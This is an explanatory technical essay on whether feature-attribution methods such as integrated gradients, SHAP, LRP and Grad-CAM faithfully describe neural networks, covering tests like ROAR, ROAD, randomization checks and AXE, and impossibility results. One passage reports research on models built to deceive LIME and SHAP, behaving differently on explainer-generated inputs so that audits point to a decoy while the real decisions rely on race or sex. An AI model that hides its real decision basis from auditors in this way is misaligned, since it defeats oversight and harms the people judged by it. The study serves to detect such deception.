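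The ROAR test (short for "remove and retrain") starts with a heatmap for every training and test image. In each image, a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels is replaced with the average colour. Five new networks are then trained from scratch on the altered training images, and their accuracy is measured on the altered test images. Lower accuracy counts in the attribution method's favour. The controls are a random ranking of pixels and a simple edge detector, neither of which depends on the network.

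On all three image datasets, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than the random ranking. (Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass.) SmoothGrad did not help either. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which uses their variance. Squaring the scores without averaging raised the basic methods slightly above random. One likely reason is that squaring moves pixels with strongly negative scores from the bottom of the ranking to the top, so part of the poor result may reflect how signs were treated more than the quality of the gradients.

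The main objection to ROAR is that it measures the accuracy of retrained networks, while the explanations describe the original one. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on choosing baselines, describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of a dataset. Hooker and colleagues concede that the networks differ, but reply that if accuracy drops sharply, the removed pixels were very likely informative for the original network too. If accuracy doesn't drop, either the removed pixels were uninformative or other pixels carry the same information. In the second case, accuracy should fall suddenly once all the pixels carrying that information are removed.

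The reply is weaker when the original network used only one of the copies. Suppose a network uses the left of the two thermometers that always agree, and ignores both the right one and a third, useless sensor. A faithful explanation gives all the credit to the left thermometer. Removing it doesn't lower accuracy, because the retrained network can use the right one. The next feature removed may well be the useless sensor, since it and the right thermometer are tied at zero credit. An unfaithful explanation that splits the credit between the thermometers gets a better score, because both are removed and accuracy collapses. Photographs contain a lot of such duplication, as the 63.53% shows, so this is a serious weakness for anyone studying one particular network.

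### Filling the holes less visibly

Retraining also introduces its own error. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explanation highlights the object, so the test cuts it out and leaves a hole in the same place. The retrained network can use the hole's position to answer correctly, so accuracy stays high and the good explanation gets a bad score.

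In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a network to classify CIFAR-10 photographs from only the shapes of the removed areas, with no pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy when some methods' heatmaps were used to choose those areas, compared with 85% for a network given the full photographs.

To fix this, they make the missing pixels hard to detect. They estimate each one from its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four that share a side with it and 1/12 for each of the four at the corners. If some neighbours are missing too, the estimates form a system of equations that a computer can solve quickly. They then add a little noise so that a network can't learn to recognise the averages.

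They compared eight attribution methods with both kinds of filling. A researcher can remove the most important pixels first, in which case a good method makes accuracy fall fast, or the least important first, in which case a good method keeps it high. These are the rank correlations between the resulting orders of the eight methods:

| Rankings compared | Average colour | Estimate from neighbours |
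|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, with retraining | -0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When the average colour filled the removed pixels, the two orders of removal gave unrelated results. SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients ranked last among four variants in one order and first in the other, but with the new filling it ranked first in both.

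The bottom two rows matter most in practice. Retraining hardly changed the ranking any more, so Rong and colleagues dropped that step and called the resulting test ROAD ("remove and debias"). This cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds. ROAD also avoids the main objection to ROAR because it tests the original network. But all eight methods were variants of two, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, so the rankings might agree less for a more varied set. Two tests can also agree because they share a bias.

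Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that blurring a finished heatmap usually improves its score on two tests of faithfulness, ROAR and ROAD. The blurring used neither the image nor the network, so it couldn't add information about what the network does. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. Replacing each heatmap value with the highest one nearby improved the scores in 74 and 76 comparisons, respectively.

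This alone doesn't prove that the scores are wrong. Blurring a heatmap adds no information, but the blurred version may still rank the pixels better, just as the average of several noisy measurements can be closer to the truth than any one of them. A second result is stronger evidence against the scores. On photographs of birds, Song and colleagues removed half the pixels of each image at random, and retrained networks still reached 71% accuracy. When they removed a single random rectangle of the same area, accuracy was 28%. Both sets of pixels were chosen at random, but the rectangle gets a much better score because it can hide a whole bird, while scattered gaps leave the bird recognisable. ROAR therefore rewards compact heatmaps whether or not they describe the network. Someone using it to compare a CNN's clustered heatmaps with an MLP's grainy ones could easily mistake this bias for a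 difference in faithfulness.

### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) kept the image the same and replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down. They compared the heatmaps before and after each step. If a heatmap describes what a network has learned, it should change when the trained weights are replaced. Their networks included a large CNN for photographs, a small CNN for pictures of clothing, and an MLP for handwritten digits.

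The gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their heatmaps hardly changed however much of the network was random. Those heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a digit, although the shuffled labels gave the network nothing to learn about what digits look like.

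Heatmaps from integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized. But when the signs of the scores were counted, the rank correlation with the original heatmap fell to zero almost as soon as the top layer changed. The outline survives because both methods multiply by the input. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets a score of zero, so in an image of a digit only the strokes can get nonzero scores, whatever the weights are. Anyone who judges such a heatmap by its shape is therefore partly judging the original picture.

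This is strong evidence against trusting a heatmap just because it looks sensible. But *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons not to use the test to rank methods. The first is that noise scores very well. The usual measure of visual similarity depends on how two heatmaps vary together, and two sets of random numbers don't vary together. A method that ignored the network and drew new random numbers each time would therefore pass easily. Gradients are noisy, which may be part of why they do well.

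The second reason is that a faithful heatmap should sometimes stay similar after weights are randomized. Suppose the lower layers compute only ReLU(x₁) and the top layer multiplies the result by a weight. Replacing that weight with a random number can change the score of x₁, but x₂ can't affect the output, so its correct score is zero before and after. When Binder and colleagues randomized only the upper layers of VGG-16, features such as the surface of a lake remained unimportant because the lower layers barely responded to them. In a ResNet, where some connections skip over layers, randomizing one layer left the network's outputs strongly correlated with the original ones, so an explanation that changed completely would have been wrong.

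The choice of task matters too. If each picture shows one object on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used pictures with two objects, only one of which decided the label. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation passed this test, so the earlier failure of guided backpropagation was at least partly due to the task. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to randomization, but suggests that random weights make the network less smooth and the gradients noisier, an effect that can make the test too easy.

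Binder and colleagues also found that the randomization test conflicts with perturbation tests. When they covered parts of photographs with blurred patches, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, which is the opposite of their order under randomization. Both results can be correct. Most networks that recognise birds probably use the bird's outline, so a method that always highlights outlines will often find pixels that matter without revealing anything about the particular network. The edge detector in the ROAR experiments did at least as well as the three basic methods, possibly for the same reason.

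None of these critics disputes that an explanation should depend on the network's weights. Adebayo and colleagues offered their test as a check to run before using a method, and it still works for that on a suitable task. It is especially useful for comparing networks, because a method that ignores the weights would make two networks of the same design appear to use the same evidence, whatever they had learned.

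### Planting the answer

Researchers can also build a case in which they know the correct explanation. *XAI-Units* (2025) adapts unit tests, which programmers use as small checks with known correct results, to attribution methods. How much such a test can show depends on where the researcher puts the known answer.

An answer planted in the data gives a weaker test of faithfulness. In the 16-feature dataset, Hooker and colleagues knew which four features carried information, but a network trained on such data might use only one or two. A faithful explanation would then score lower for leaving out the rest.

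It is safer to build the network so that part of the correct explanation is known in advance. Taimeskhanov and colleagues did this by cutting off the bottom of VGG-16's last feature maps. Any score in the strip the network could not use was an error, whatever the network had learned elsewhere. The test identifies some pixels that should get zero, but it doesn't show how to divide the credit among the others.

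Benchmarks often use a linear model's weights as the correct explanation, since they appear to be a complete answer key. Rawal and colleagues object that this key is the same for every case, although local explanations should differ between cases. Under this key, the investor's contributions would count as wrong. They also object that measures based on order or sign ignore large differences between models. Such a measure gives an explanation the same score whether the model's two weights are 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.99 and 0.98.

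Success on planted answers carries over only to networks that resemble the test case in the relevant way. For example, integrated gradients and gradient times input would both pass a benchmark of linear models, but they disagree about g. Failures are more informative than successes. Grad-CAM's error in the modified VGG-16 proves that the method can go wrong in a realistic network, although we don't know how often this happens in unmodified ones.

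### Do the tests agree?

Tests of faithfulness often rank explanations differently, which suggests that they don't all measure the same property. Sarpong and Commey report that Tomsett and colleagues found in 2020 that several popular measures of faithfulness correlated only weakly, and that one measure often ranked a method highest while another ranked it lowest. Sarpong and Commey advise researchers to use several different measures and to report where they conflict. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes similar conflicts between ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion. It also reports that Fake-CAM, an attribution method that is wrong by design, can outperform leading methods on existing measures.

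Shanklin and colleagues argue that much of this disagreement is legitimate. They examine two measures for explanations that select a few features as the reason for a prediction. Sufficiency is the drop in the model's score when only the selected features remain, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the selected features are removed, so higher is better. They prove that these two measures and infidelity can each reverse the others' rankings.

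In an invented example, a network adds 0.6 to the probability of "duck" if it detects a head, a wing or both, and another 0.4 if it detects water. It therefore gives a picture with all three a probability of 1.

| Selected feature | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 1 - 0.6 = 0.4 | 1 - 1 = 0 |
| Water | 1 - 0.4 = 0.6 | 1 - 0.6 = 0.4 |

The head is the better explanation by the first measure and the water by the second. The head supports the prediction more strongly on its own than the water does, but the network could do without it because the wing is also visible. On this view, a test can show whether "the head is important" is true only after someone decides whether it means that the head was enough or that the head was needed. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure should depend on what people will use the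 explanation for.

That accounts well for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but not for conflicts that come from the colour of a patch or the shape of a hole, because nobody intends an explanation as a claim about those. Rong and colleagues raised the agreement between two orders of removal from about zero to about 0.6 by filling the holes differently, so much of that disagreement came from a fault in the test. Shanklin and colleagues allow for this by saying that the choice of replacement value may be part of the claim or only part of the measurement, depending on the setting.

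### Evaluation without ground truth

Rawal and colleagues propose a test called AXE that needs neither an answer key nor altered inputs. It rests on the idea that important features should help someone predict what the model does. For tabular data, it works as follows:

1. Take the *n* most important features in the explanation of one case.
2. Find the *k* cases in the dataset that are most similar to it on those features alone.
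3. Use the model's predictions for those neighbours to guess its prediction for the original case.
4. Repeat this for every case, each with its own explanation, and report the share of correct guesses.

Suppose a model predicts 1 whenever x₁ is positive and ignores x₂, and the data form four clusters around (2, 2), (-2, 2), (-2, -2) and (2, -2). For the case (2, 2), the nearest neighbours on x₁ come from the two right-hand clusters, and the model predicts 1 for all of them. The nearest neighbours on x₂ come from the two upper clusters, where the predictions are mixed, so using them to guess the model's prediction is no better than chance. AXE therefore correctly ranks the explanation that names x₁ above the one that names x₂. A perturbation test that changes each feature slightly can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because x₁ stays positive and the prediction doesn't change.

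AXE can be coarse for a single case. Rawal and colleagues scored four explanations of one diabetes prediction, using *n* = 4 and *k* = 5 neighbours. SHAP scored 1.0, integrated gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the gradient 0.4. The gap between SHAP and integrated gradients is a difference of one neighbour.

Rawal and colleagues' main experiment used models built to deceive LIME or SHAP. Each model based its decisions about real people on a protected feature, such as race or sex, but behaved differently on the artificial inputs these methods create, so that they would identify a harmless decoy as the important feature. The researchers scored explanations that named the protected feature and explanations that named a decoy. AXE gave the correct explanations the better score in all ten tests. A measure that alters the top feature and checks for a large change in the prediction succeeded in seven,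 and one that alters the other features and checks for a small change succeeded in three. These two perturbation measures failed in the other tests because they also rely on artificial inputs.

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) go further in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* and say that AXE can determine when a model uses protected attributes. That is true only if no other feature is a good substitute. AXE measures whether a feature predicts the model's output, and a feature can do that without being used in the calculation. If a network uses only the left thermometer, the right one gets an equally good AXE score. In the paper's experiment, the decoys were poor substitutes because they recovered only about 68% to 77% of the predictions. Real data often contain better substitutes, such as the category "husband" for a person's sex.

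AXE also can't show which of two models an explanation fits better if both make the same predictions on the dataset. It uses only the dataset, the predictions and the explanation, so any given explanation gets the same score for a CNN and an MLP that label every case identically. Rawal and colleagues accept this on principle because they think a model's behaviour on inputs outside the data should not affect its explanation. Their position is reasonable if the model will only be used on similar data, but much less so if the data could change, for example because one thermometer might break.

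In *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, a 2025 conference paper, Tan proposed another test, sensitivity consistency, which holds that the parts of an image that affect the prediction should also affect the explanation. Tan divided each image into 15 to 20 regions and hid random sets of them 5,000 times. For each region, he calculated how strongly hiding it affected the prediction and the heatmap, then took the rank correlation between the two lists.

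On handwritten digits, nearly every method scored above 0.6. On CIFAR-10 photographs, LRP fell from 0.609 to -0.012, no better than a random explanation, while DeepLIFT still scored 0.351. A method that does well on simple images may therefore do poorly on more complex ones. But the photographs may not be the only reason for LRP's drop, because the network also changed, from a small CNN to a ResNet18. The ResNet18 contains batch normalization, which may also have caused LRP's trouble with the MLP trained on digits.

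Tan acknowledges that images with hidden regions are unlike the training data. The test can also penalize a correct explanation, because a correct explanation may stay the same when the prediction changes. For example, the gradient of a linear model explains it exactly but is the same for every input, so it doesn't change when hiding a region changes the prediction. In a study, 21 people gave higher ratings to the methods with higher consistency, but their ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

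Tan ran a second version of the test that switches off groups of weights instead of hiding regions. Convolutional layers were far more consistent than fully connected ones, whichever method he used. He attributes this partly to the test itself, because a convolutional layer divides into separate channels, while switching off any part of a fully connected layer disturbs the rest. A CNN could therefore score higher than an MLP even if its explanations were no more faithful.

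*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) takes pairs of about equally good models that disagree about the most important feature and checks whether each is more sensitive to its own top feature than to the other's. For example, if a CNN's heatmap highlights a bird's head and an MLP's highlights the wing, a researcher can cover each part in turn and measure how much each network's prediction changes. If the CNN responds more to covering the head and the MLP to covering the wing, this would show that both explanations are right and that the networks differ. The result still depends on what replaces the covered part, and the test can miss what a network uses if either the head or the wing is enough for its prediction.

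## What does a correctly computed attribution prove?

A correctly computed attribution is true for the chosen method and baseline, but it is often about something narrower than people want to know. An integrated gradients score describes the average slope along one line from the baseline to the input. Readers usually want to know whether a small change to the feature would change the output, or whether the feature is related to what the network is meant to predict.

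### One score, three networks

A network with a single input x is enough to show the gap. Take a baseline of 0 and an input of 1.

| Network | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Integrated gradients | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 2ReLU(x) - 2ReLU(x - 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3ReLU(x) - 4ReLU(x - 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

All three networks get a score of 1, because a single feature has to account for the whole change in output. You therefore can't tell them apart by the score, even though a small increase in x raises the first network's output, doesn't affect the second's and lowers the third's.

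*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for attribution methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the output and its baseline value. Linearity means that if a network computes the sum of two functions, each input's score is the sum of its scores for those functions. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

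Suppose someone has a rule for turning attributions into answers to a yes-or-no question about the network's behaviour near the input, such as whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output. The rule's sensitivity is the probability that it answers yes when yes is correct. Its specificity is the probability that it answers no when no is correct. Both are measured on the network where the rule does worst. The theorem states that, for some such questions,

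specificity ≤ 1 - sensitivity

No rule based on the attribution can do better than a biased coin, which reaches this limit without any information about the network. For example, a coin that lands on "yes" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3.

The table's three networks illustrate the proof. A rule that depends only on the score must return yes with the same probability, p, for all three. Its sensitivity is then at most p, because of the first network, and its specificity is at most 1 - p, because of the third. The argument extends to networks with many features because linearity makes it possible to add one-variable functions like these and compute the attributions of the sum from its parts. For SHAP, which compares the output with an average over background data, the functions must also bend in a way that leaves this average unchanged.

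The theorem therefore applies only to model classes flexible enough to bend between the baseline and the input. Bilodeau and colleagues call such classes moderately rich, and neural networks easily qualify. Linear models don't, because a linear function that rises by 1 between 0 and 1 must have a slope of 1 everywhere. The baseline must also lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood the question is about. With a baseline of 0.99, the three networks would get scores of 0.01, 0 and -0.01, which would reveal how each one behaves near the input.

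The plain gradient isn't complete, and the theorem doesn't apply to it when the question concerns a small enough neighbourhood. At x = 1 the gradient is 1, 0 and -1 for the three networks, which correctly answers the question. For this purpose it does better than a complete method, even though completeness is a desirable property.

The theorem shows that a method can satisfy both completeness and linearity and still be useless for a particular question. People sometimes report it as a proof that the axioms of attribution contradict each other, which it is not, and integrated gradients satisfies both of these axioms. The theorem also differs from Han and colleagues' "no free lunch" theorem, which concerns the errors of a linear approximation outside its own neighbourhood.

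Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to two common uses of attributions, finding spurious features and recourse (working out what a person could change to get a different decision). They point out that once someone has stated the question precisely, running the network on suitable inputs can work better than an attribution. In the example, running the network once at x = 1.1 answers the question.

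### What an explanation rules out

An attribution that can't answer one question might still reveal something else about the network. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an explanation reveals anything beyond the prediction. A revised version of the paper replaces the original definition of an informative explanation with a more intuitive one.

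The new definition starts from the set of functions that the model could be, given what the user already knows. The model's prediction for one input rules out the functions that give a different output there, and an explanation of that prediction can rule out more. Whether these extra exclusions matter depends on the patterns of outputs that the remaining functions could produce on a random sample of other inputs. The explanation is informative if, for large enough samples, it has some chance of excluding a pattern that the prediction alone allowed. If it excludes none, the user has learned nothing from it about how the model treats other inputs.

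If the user knows that the model is linear, one prediction and its gradient determine the whole function. If the user knows only that it is linear apart from tiny wiggles, the gradient is uninformative, however small the wiggles are. This is because any function that gives the same prediction as the model can be changed very close to the input, and nowhere else, so that it has the reported gradient there. The changed function is consistent with the explanation, and its outputs on the rest of the sample stay the same.

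Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other kinds of explanation, including two that are not attributions: anchors and counterfactuals. An anchor is a rule, such as "income below $20,000", together with the share of inputs satisfying it that get the same label. A counterfactual is another input that gets a different label.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the user knows only that the model is | Informative if the user also knows that |
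|---|---|---|
| Gradient | A differentiable function, even one with limited slopes | The slopes are limited and change at a limited rate |
| SHAP, filling in missing features independently | A decision tree, or a sum of trees with one per feature | The model is a single tree of limited depth |
| Anchor | A decision tree | The tree has limited depth, or the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual | A decision tree or a continuous function | The tree has limited depth, or no closer input gets a different label |

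The result for sums of trees is surprising because, for these models, SHAP computes exactly how much each feature adds to the output compared with that feature's average contribution. But a tree of unlimited depth can give a different output for ages between 40.0 and 40.1 than for all other ages, so the exact contribution of age for a 40-year-old implies nothing about a 41-year-old.

Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of explanations remains uninformative for the function classes in the middle column (with anchors, as long as the rules don't overlap), because a function can satisfy each explanation by changing in a tiny region. Averaging SHAP scores over many cases to get an overall picture of a model has the same problem, unless something else is known about the model.

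The restriction has to suit the explanation. For gradients, it has to limit how fast the slope changes as well as how steep the function is, because a slope of limited steepness could still change right next to the input. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, then after a step of length d the output differs from the value predicted from the gradient by at most βd²/2. If the slope is 2 and β is 1, a step of 0.1 raises the output by 0.2, give or take 0.005. If β is 1,000, the margin is 5, and the prediction is useless for a step of that size.

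Developers could instead supply a guarantee with each explanation. Günther and colleagues call an explanation locally stable if it changes only slowly within a stated distance of the input. They show that knowing this makes gradients informative even when nothing else limits how fast the slope changes. The earlier example g = ReLU(x₁) - ReLU(x₁ - 1) + 0.5x₂ has a gradient of (0, 0.5) at (2, 1), and the gradient stays the same wherever x₁ is above 1, whatever the value of x₂. A user who knows this can calculate that the output at (1.9, 1) is still 1.5.

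An explanation can also be uninformative simply because we already know a lot about the model, which is harmless. For example, the one-filter linear CNN described earlier always outputs a fixed multiple of the average input. If we know this, we can calculate the multiple from one prediction, unless the average is zero, so an attribution adds nothing.

The definition counts only patterns that the explanation rules out with certainty. A doctor who learns that some behaviour of a model is very unlikely has learned something, but the definition doesn't count it. Günther and colleagues leave arguments from probability to future research. An explanation does count as informative if it restricts the model only in a tiny region that no user asks about, so they call informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

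The result for SHAP also assumes that every feature varies continuously. SHAP scores depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the case being explained. With continuous features, a random sample almost never contains such inputs, so the scores don't restrict the model's outputs on the sample. Real tables contain many such inputs, because many people have the same sex or the same age in whole years. Günther and colleagues show that SHAP is informative for models that are constant within each cell of a known grid, a setting closer to a table of categories.

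Even on a grid, SHAP can fail if the features duplicate each other. Günther and colleagues place all the data on the diagonal, where x₁ = x₂, as with the two thermometers that always agree. If the user also knows that the model's average output is zero, SHAP becomes completely uninformative. The scores then depend on the model's outputs for pairs of unequal readings, which never occur, and those outputs can be anything.

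### Features that carry no signal

The theorems so far concern what an attribution reveals about a model. Many people also use attributions to learn about the world, such as which symptoms accompany a disease. This can fail even when the model is simple and fully known.

Suppose x₁ = signal + noise and x₂ = noise, with the same noise in both, and the task is to recover the signal. The model x₁ - x₂ does this perfectly. But x₂ has no statistical relation to the signal, so a model that used only x₂ could do no better than chance. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable, because it improves predictions by removing irrelevant variation from another feature.

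*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model has to correct for age to tell whether a patient's blood pressure is unusual.

If the signal is 1 and the noise is 3, the features are x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3, and the model outputs x₁ − x₂ = 1. The gradient is (1, -1). With a baseline of zero, the methods that measure contributions all give (4, -3), because the model is linear. These scores are correct, since the second feature lowers the model's output by 3. But a doctor who saw a large negative score for age might wrongly conclude that age protects against the disease.

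The two noises don't have to be identical. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, consider a signal of -1 or 1 and noises with correlation c and standard deviations s₁ and s₂. In the best possible classifier, the ratio of the suppressor's weight to the weight of x₁ is

-c × s₁/s₂

The suppressor, x₂, gets a weight whenever the noises are correlated, and that weight can be arbitrarily large. With c = 0.8, s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 0.5, the weight of x₂ is -3.2 times that of x₁, so the gradient ranks x₂ first even though it contains no signal. This is partly a matter of units, because x₂ varies less than x₁. If x₁ has a weight of 1, the standard deviation of the contributions is about 2.2 for x₁ and 1.6 for x₂. Ranking by contribution therefore puts x₁ first on average, but x₂ still appears important.

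Perturbation tests don't reveal the problem. In the model x₁ - x₂, setting x₂ to zero leaves the noise in the output, which raises the mean squared error from zero to the variance of the noise. Shuffling the values of x₂ among the cases raises the error to twice that variance, because it adds another case's noise without removing the original. Both tests correctly show that x₂ matters to the model.

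Haufe and colleagues want a non-zero score to imply that a feature is statistically associated with the target. They list many methods that violate this requirement, including the gradient, integrated gradients, LRP, LIME and SHAP. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) tested popular methods on simulated data and found that many performed poorly by this standard.

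The linear activation pattern is one method that meets the requirement in this example. It replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. For x₁ - x₂ the output is the signal, which has a variance of 1 and no relation to x₂, so the pattern is (1, 0). This correctly shows which feature carries the signal, but an attribution of zero for x₂ would be unfaithful to the model, because raising x₂ by 1 lowers the output by 1. The better conclusion is that the usual scores describe the model and can't establish that a feature is related to the disease.

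Haufe and colleagues also doubt that such a model "uses" the suppressor, since the model's output is statistically independent of it. The answer depends on whether age changes alone or together with blood pressure. If a nurse enters the wrong age, the prediction changes, but if a patient grows older and their blood pressure rises by the normal amount, the two effects cancel and the prediction stays the same. The attribution describes the effect of the nurse's error, while a patient is more likely to be interested in the effect of growing older.

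Examining the model more closely doesn't show whether x₂ carries evidence about the disease, because different data can produce the same weights. If x₂ were an independent measurement that was lower in people with the disease, it would carry such evidence, but the model might still be x₁ - x₂, with the same scores of (4, -3). To distinguish the two situations, a researcher has to examine the data, for example by checking whether x₂ differs between people with and without the disease.

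### Do trained networks escape these results?

One could object that the theorems are about worst cases. They allow the model to be any function in a very large class, including functions that bend sharply right next to the input to match an explanation. Training doesn't produce functions at random, so an engineer may reasonably expect an ordinary network to behave more regularly.

This reply doesn't affect the argument about suppressors, which needs only a linear model with two features. That model is the best one for the data, so the better a network learns such a task, the more it should rely on the suppressor.

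The reply has some force against the other two results, but the size of a network isn't a strong enough restriction. SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth, but a tree with 30 levels can have more than a billion leaves. Günther and colleagues' proof uses a sample large enough to put data in every leaf, so limiting the depth may have no practical effect on a dataset of ordinary size. Neural networks of a fixed size are also very flexible. The networks that Adebayo and colleagues trained on shuffled labels memorised more than 95% of them, so a user can't rule out many patterns of predictions from the architecture alone.

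Whether the gradient is informative therefore depends on the function the network learns in training. CNNs and MLPs with ReLUs are piecewise linear, so the gradient is exactly right until a change in the input switches some unit on or off. Anyone with the weights can calculate how far the input can move in a given direction before this happens. If that distance is large compared with the changes that matter, the gradient is good evidence about their effects. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee a large distance for either architecture, so it has to be measured near the input in question.

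Networks trained to resist small changes to their inputs often have clearer gradients, and Günther and colleagues see this as consistent with their theory. However, their theorem for gradients requires a limit on how fast the gradient changes, and a network can be insensitive to small input changes without meeting this requirement. Their results also concern tabular data, so applying them to photographs is an extrapolation.

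Bilodeau and colleagues address the reply more directly by proving a version of their result for average cases as well as worst cases, although any average depends on which networks one considers likely. They also found that attributions can fail on trained ReLU networks and CNNs, so the problem is not confined to functions designed to cause it.

An experiment with CNNs shows how a common inference from heatmaps can go wrong in practice. If a heatmap highlights a watermark, people often conclude that the network learned to rely on it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained CNNs to tell cats from dogs on 4,800 pictures of each, with a translucent watermark added in one of three ways:

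- In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it was a useful clue.
- In the balanced version, half of each had it, so it was no clue at all.
- In the third version, no training picture had it.

They trained 25 networks on each version. They then used integrated gradients, two forms of LRP and two other methods to explain the networks' predictions on test pictures with and without the watermark. For each heatmap, they divided the average absolute score in the watermark's area by the average absolute score in the whole picture.

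All five methods highlighted the watermark in all three groups of networks. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in the ratio, but whether the watermark had been a clue during training explained at most 3%. The heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector. Clark and colleagues conclude that a feature's visual prominence affects its score much more than what the network has learned about it does.

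This is slightly overstated, because some of the scores in the second and third groups may have been correct. A network can respond to a watermark that was absent from its training data. The table shows how well each group distinguished dogs from cats, measured as the probability that a randomly chosen dog picture gets a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat picture.

| Training pictures | Tested on confounded pictures | Tested on balanced pictures | Tested without watermarks |
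|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained without watermarks did worse when some test pictures had them, so the watermark was affecting their outputs, and a faithful heatmap should attribute some of the output to it. Ignoring whether attributions were positive or negative may also have hidden a difference between the groups. In the confounded networks the watermark should consistently count towards "dog", while in the others it could count for or against it.

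Neither point makes the usual inference valid, because a bright watermark could appear in a heatmap after any of the three kinds of training. The networks' performance did distinguish them. When the watermark stopped being a clue, the confounded networks fell from 0.92 to 0.79, while the balanced ones stayed at 0.89.

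## What can an auditor conclude from an explanation?

An auditor who receives a heatmap or a list of SHAP scores usually wants to check one of four claims: that the model used a certain feature in one person's prediction, that it never relies on a protected feature such as sex, that it has not learned a shortcut, or that it will work on new data. The auditor can test each claim directly by changing the input or the data and comparing the outputs.

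| Claim | What an attribution supports | What a direct test supports |
|---|---|---|
| The model used this feature for this person | With some methods, a non-zero score proves that the feature can affect the output | Changing the feature shows whether this person's output depended on it |
| The model never relies on a protected feature | Very little, because each score concerns one case | Changing the feature for many people limits how often it can matter |
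| The model has learned no shortcut | It can help confirm a visible shortcut that the auditor already suspects | Adding or removing a suspected shortcut measures its effect |
| The model will work on new data | Almost nothing, though it can suggest what to test | Measuring accuracy on data from the new setting gives an estimate for that setting |

In a single person's case, a non-zero score is stronger evidence than a zero. The gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion, and SHAP with independently filled-in features all give zero to any feature that the model ignores. A non-zero score from one of them proves that the output depends on the feature for at least some inputs, although those inputs may combine values that never occur together. A non-zero Grad-CAM score does not prove this, since Grad-CAM has highlighted parts of images that the network could not use. A zero may mean that the model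 ignores the feature, or only that the method missed its effect.

### A protected feature with a score of zero

An explanation can mislead an auditor even when it correctly gives a feature zero attribution. Suppose a lender gives each applicant 40 points, adds one point per €1,000 of yearly income, subtracts 20 points for part-time work, and approves anyone with at least 60. The model also receives the applicant's sex but gives it a weight of zero. Half of the applicants are women, and 60% of the women and 10% of the men work part-time. For simplicity, everyone earns €30,000.

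A woman who works part-time gets 50 points, so the lender refuses her. These are the attributions for her score:

| Method | Sex | Part-time work |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, with a man who works full-time as the baseline | 0 | -20 |
| SHAP, filling in missing features independently | 0 | -13 |
| SHAP, inferring missing features from the known ones | -2.5 | -10.5 |

The SHAP scores add up to -13 because the average applicant has 63 points. In the last row, sex gets a score because it carries information about part-time work. Learning only that the applicant is a woman lowers her expected points from 63 to 58.

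The auditor can learn more by testing the model directly. Changing the applicant's sex leaves her score at 50, and because sex has a weight of zero, changing it would not affect anyone else's score either. Changing her work from part-time to full-time raises her score to 70, and the lender approves her. By comparing the groups, the auditor can also see that women average 58 points and men 68, and that the lender approves 40% of the women and 90% of the men.

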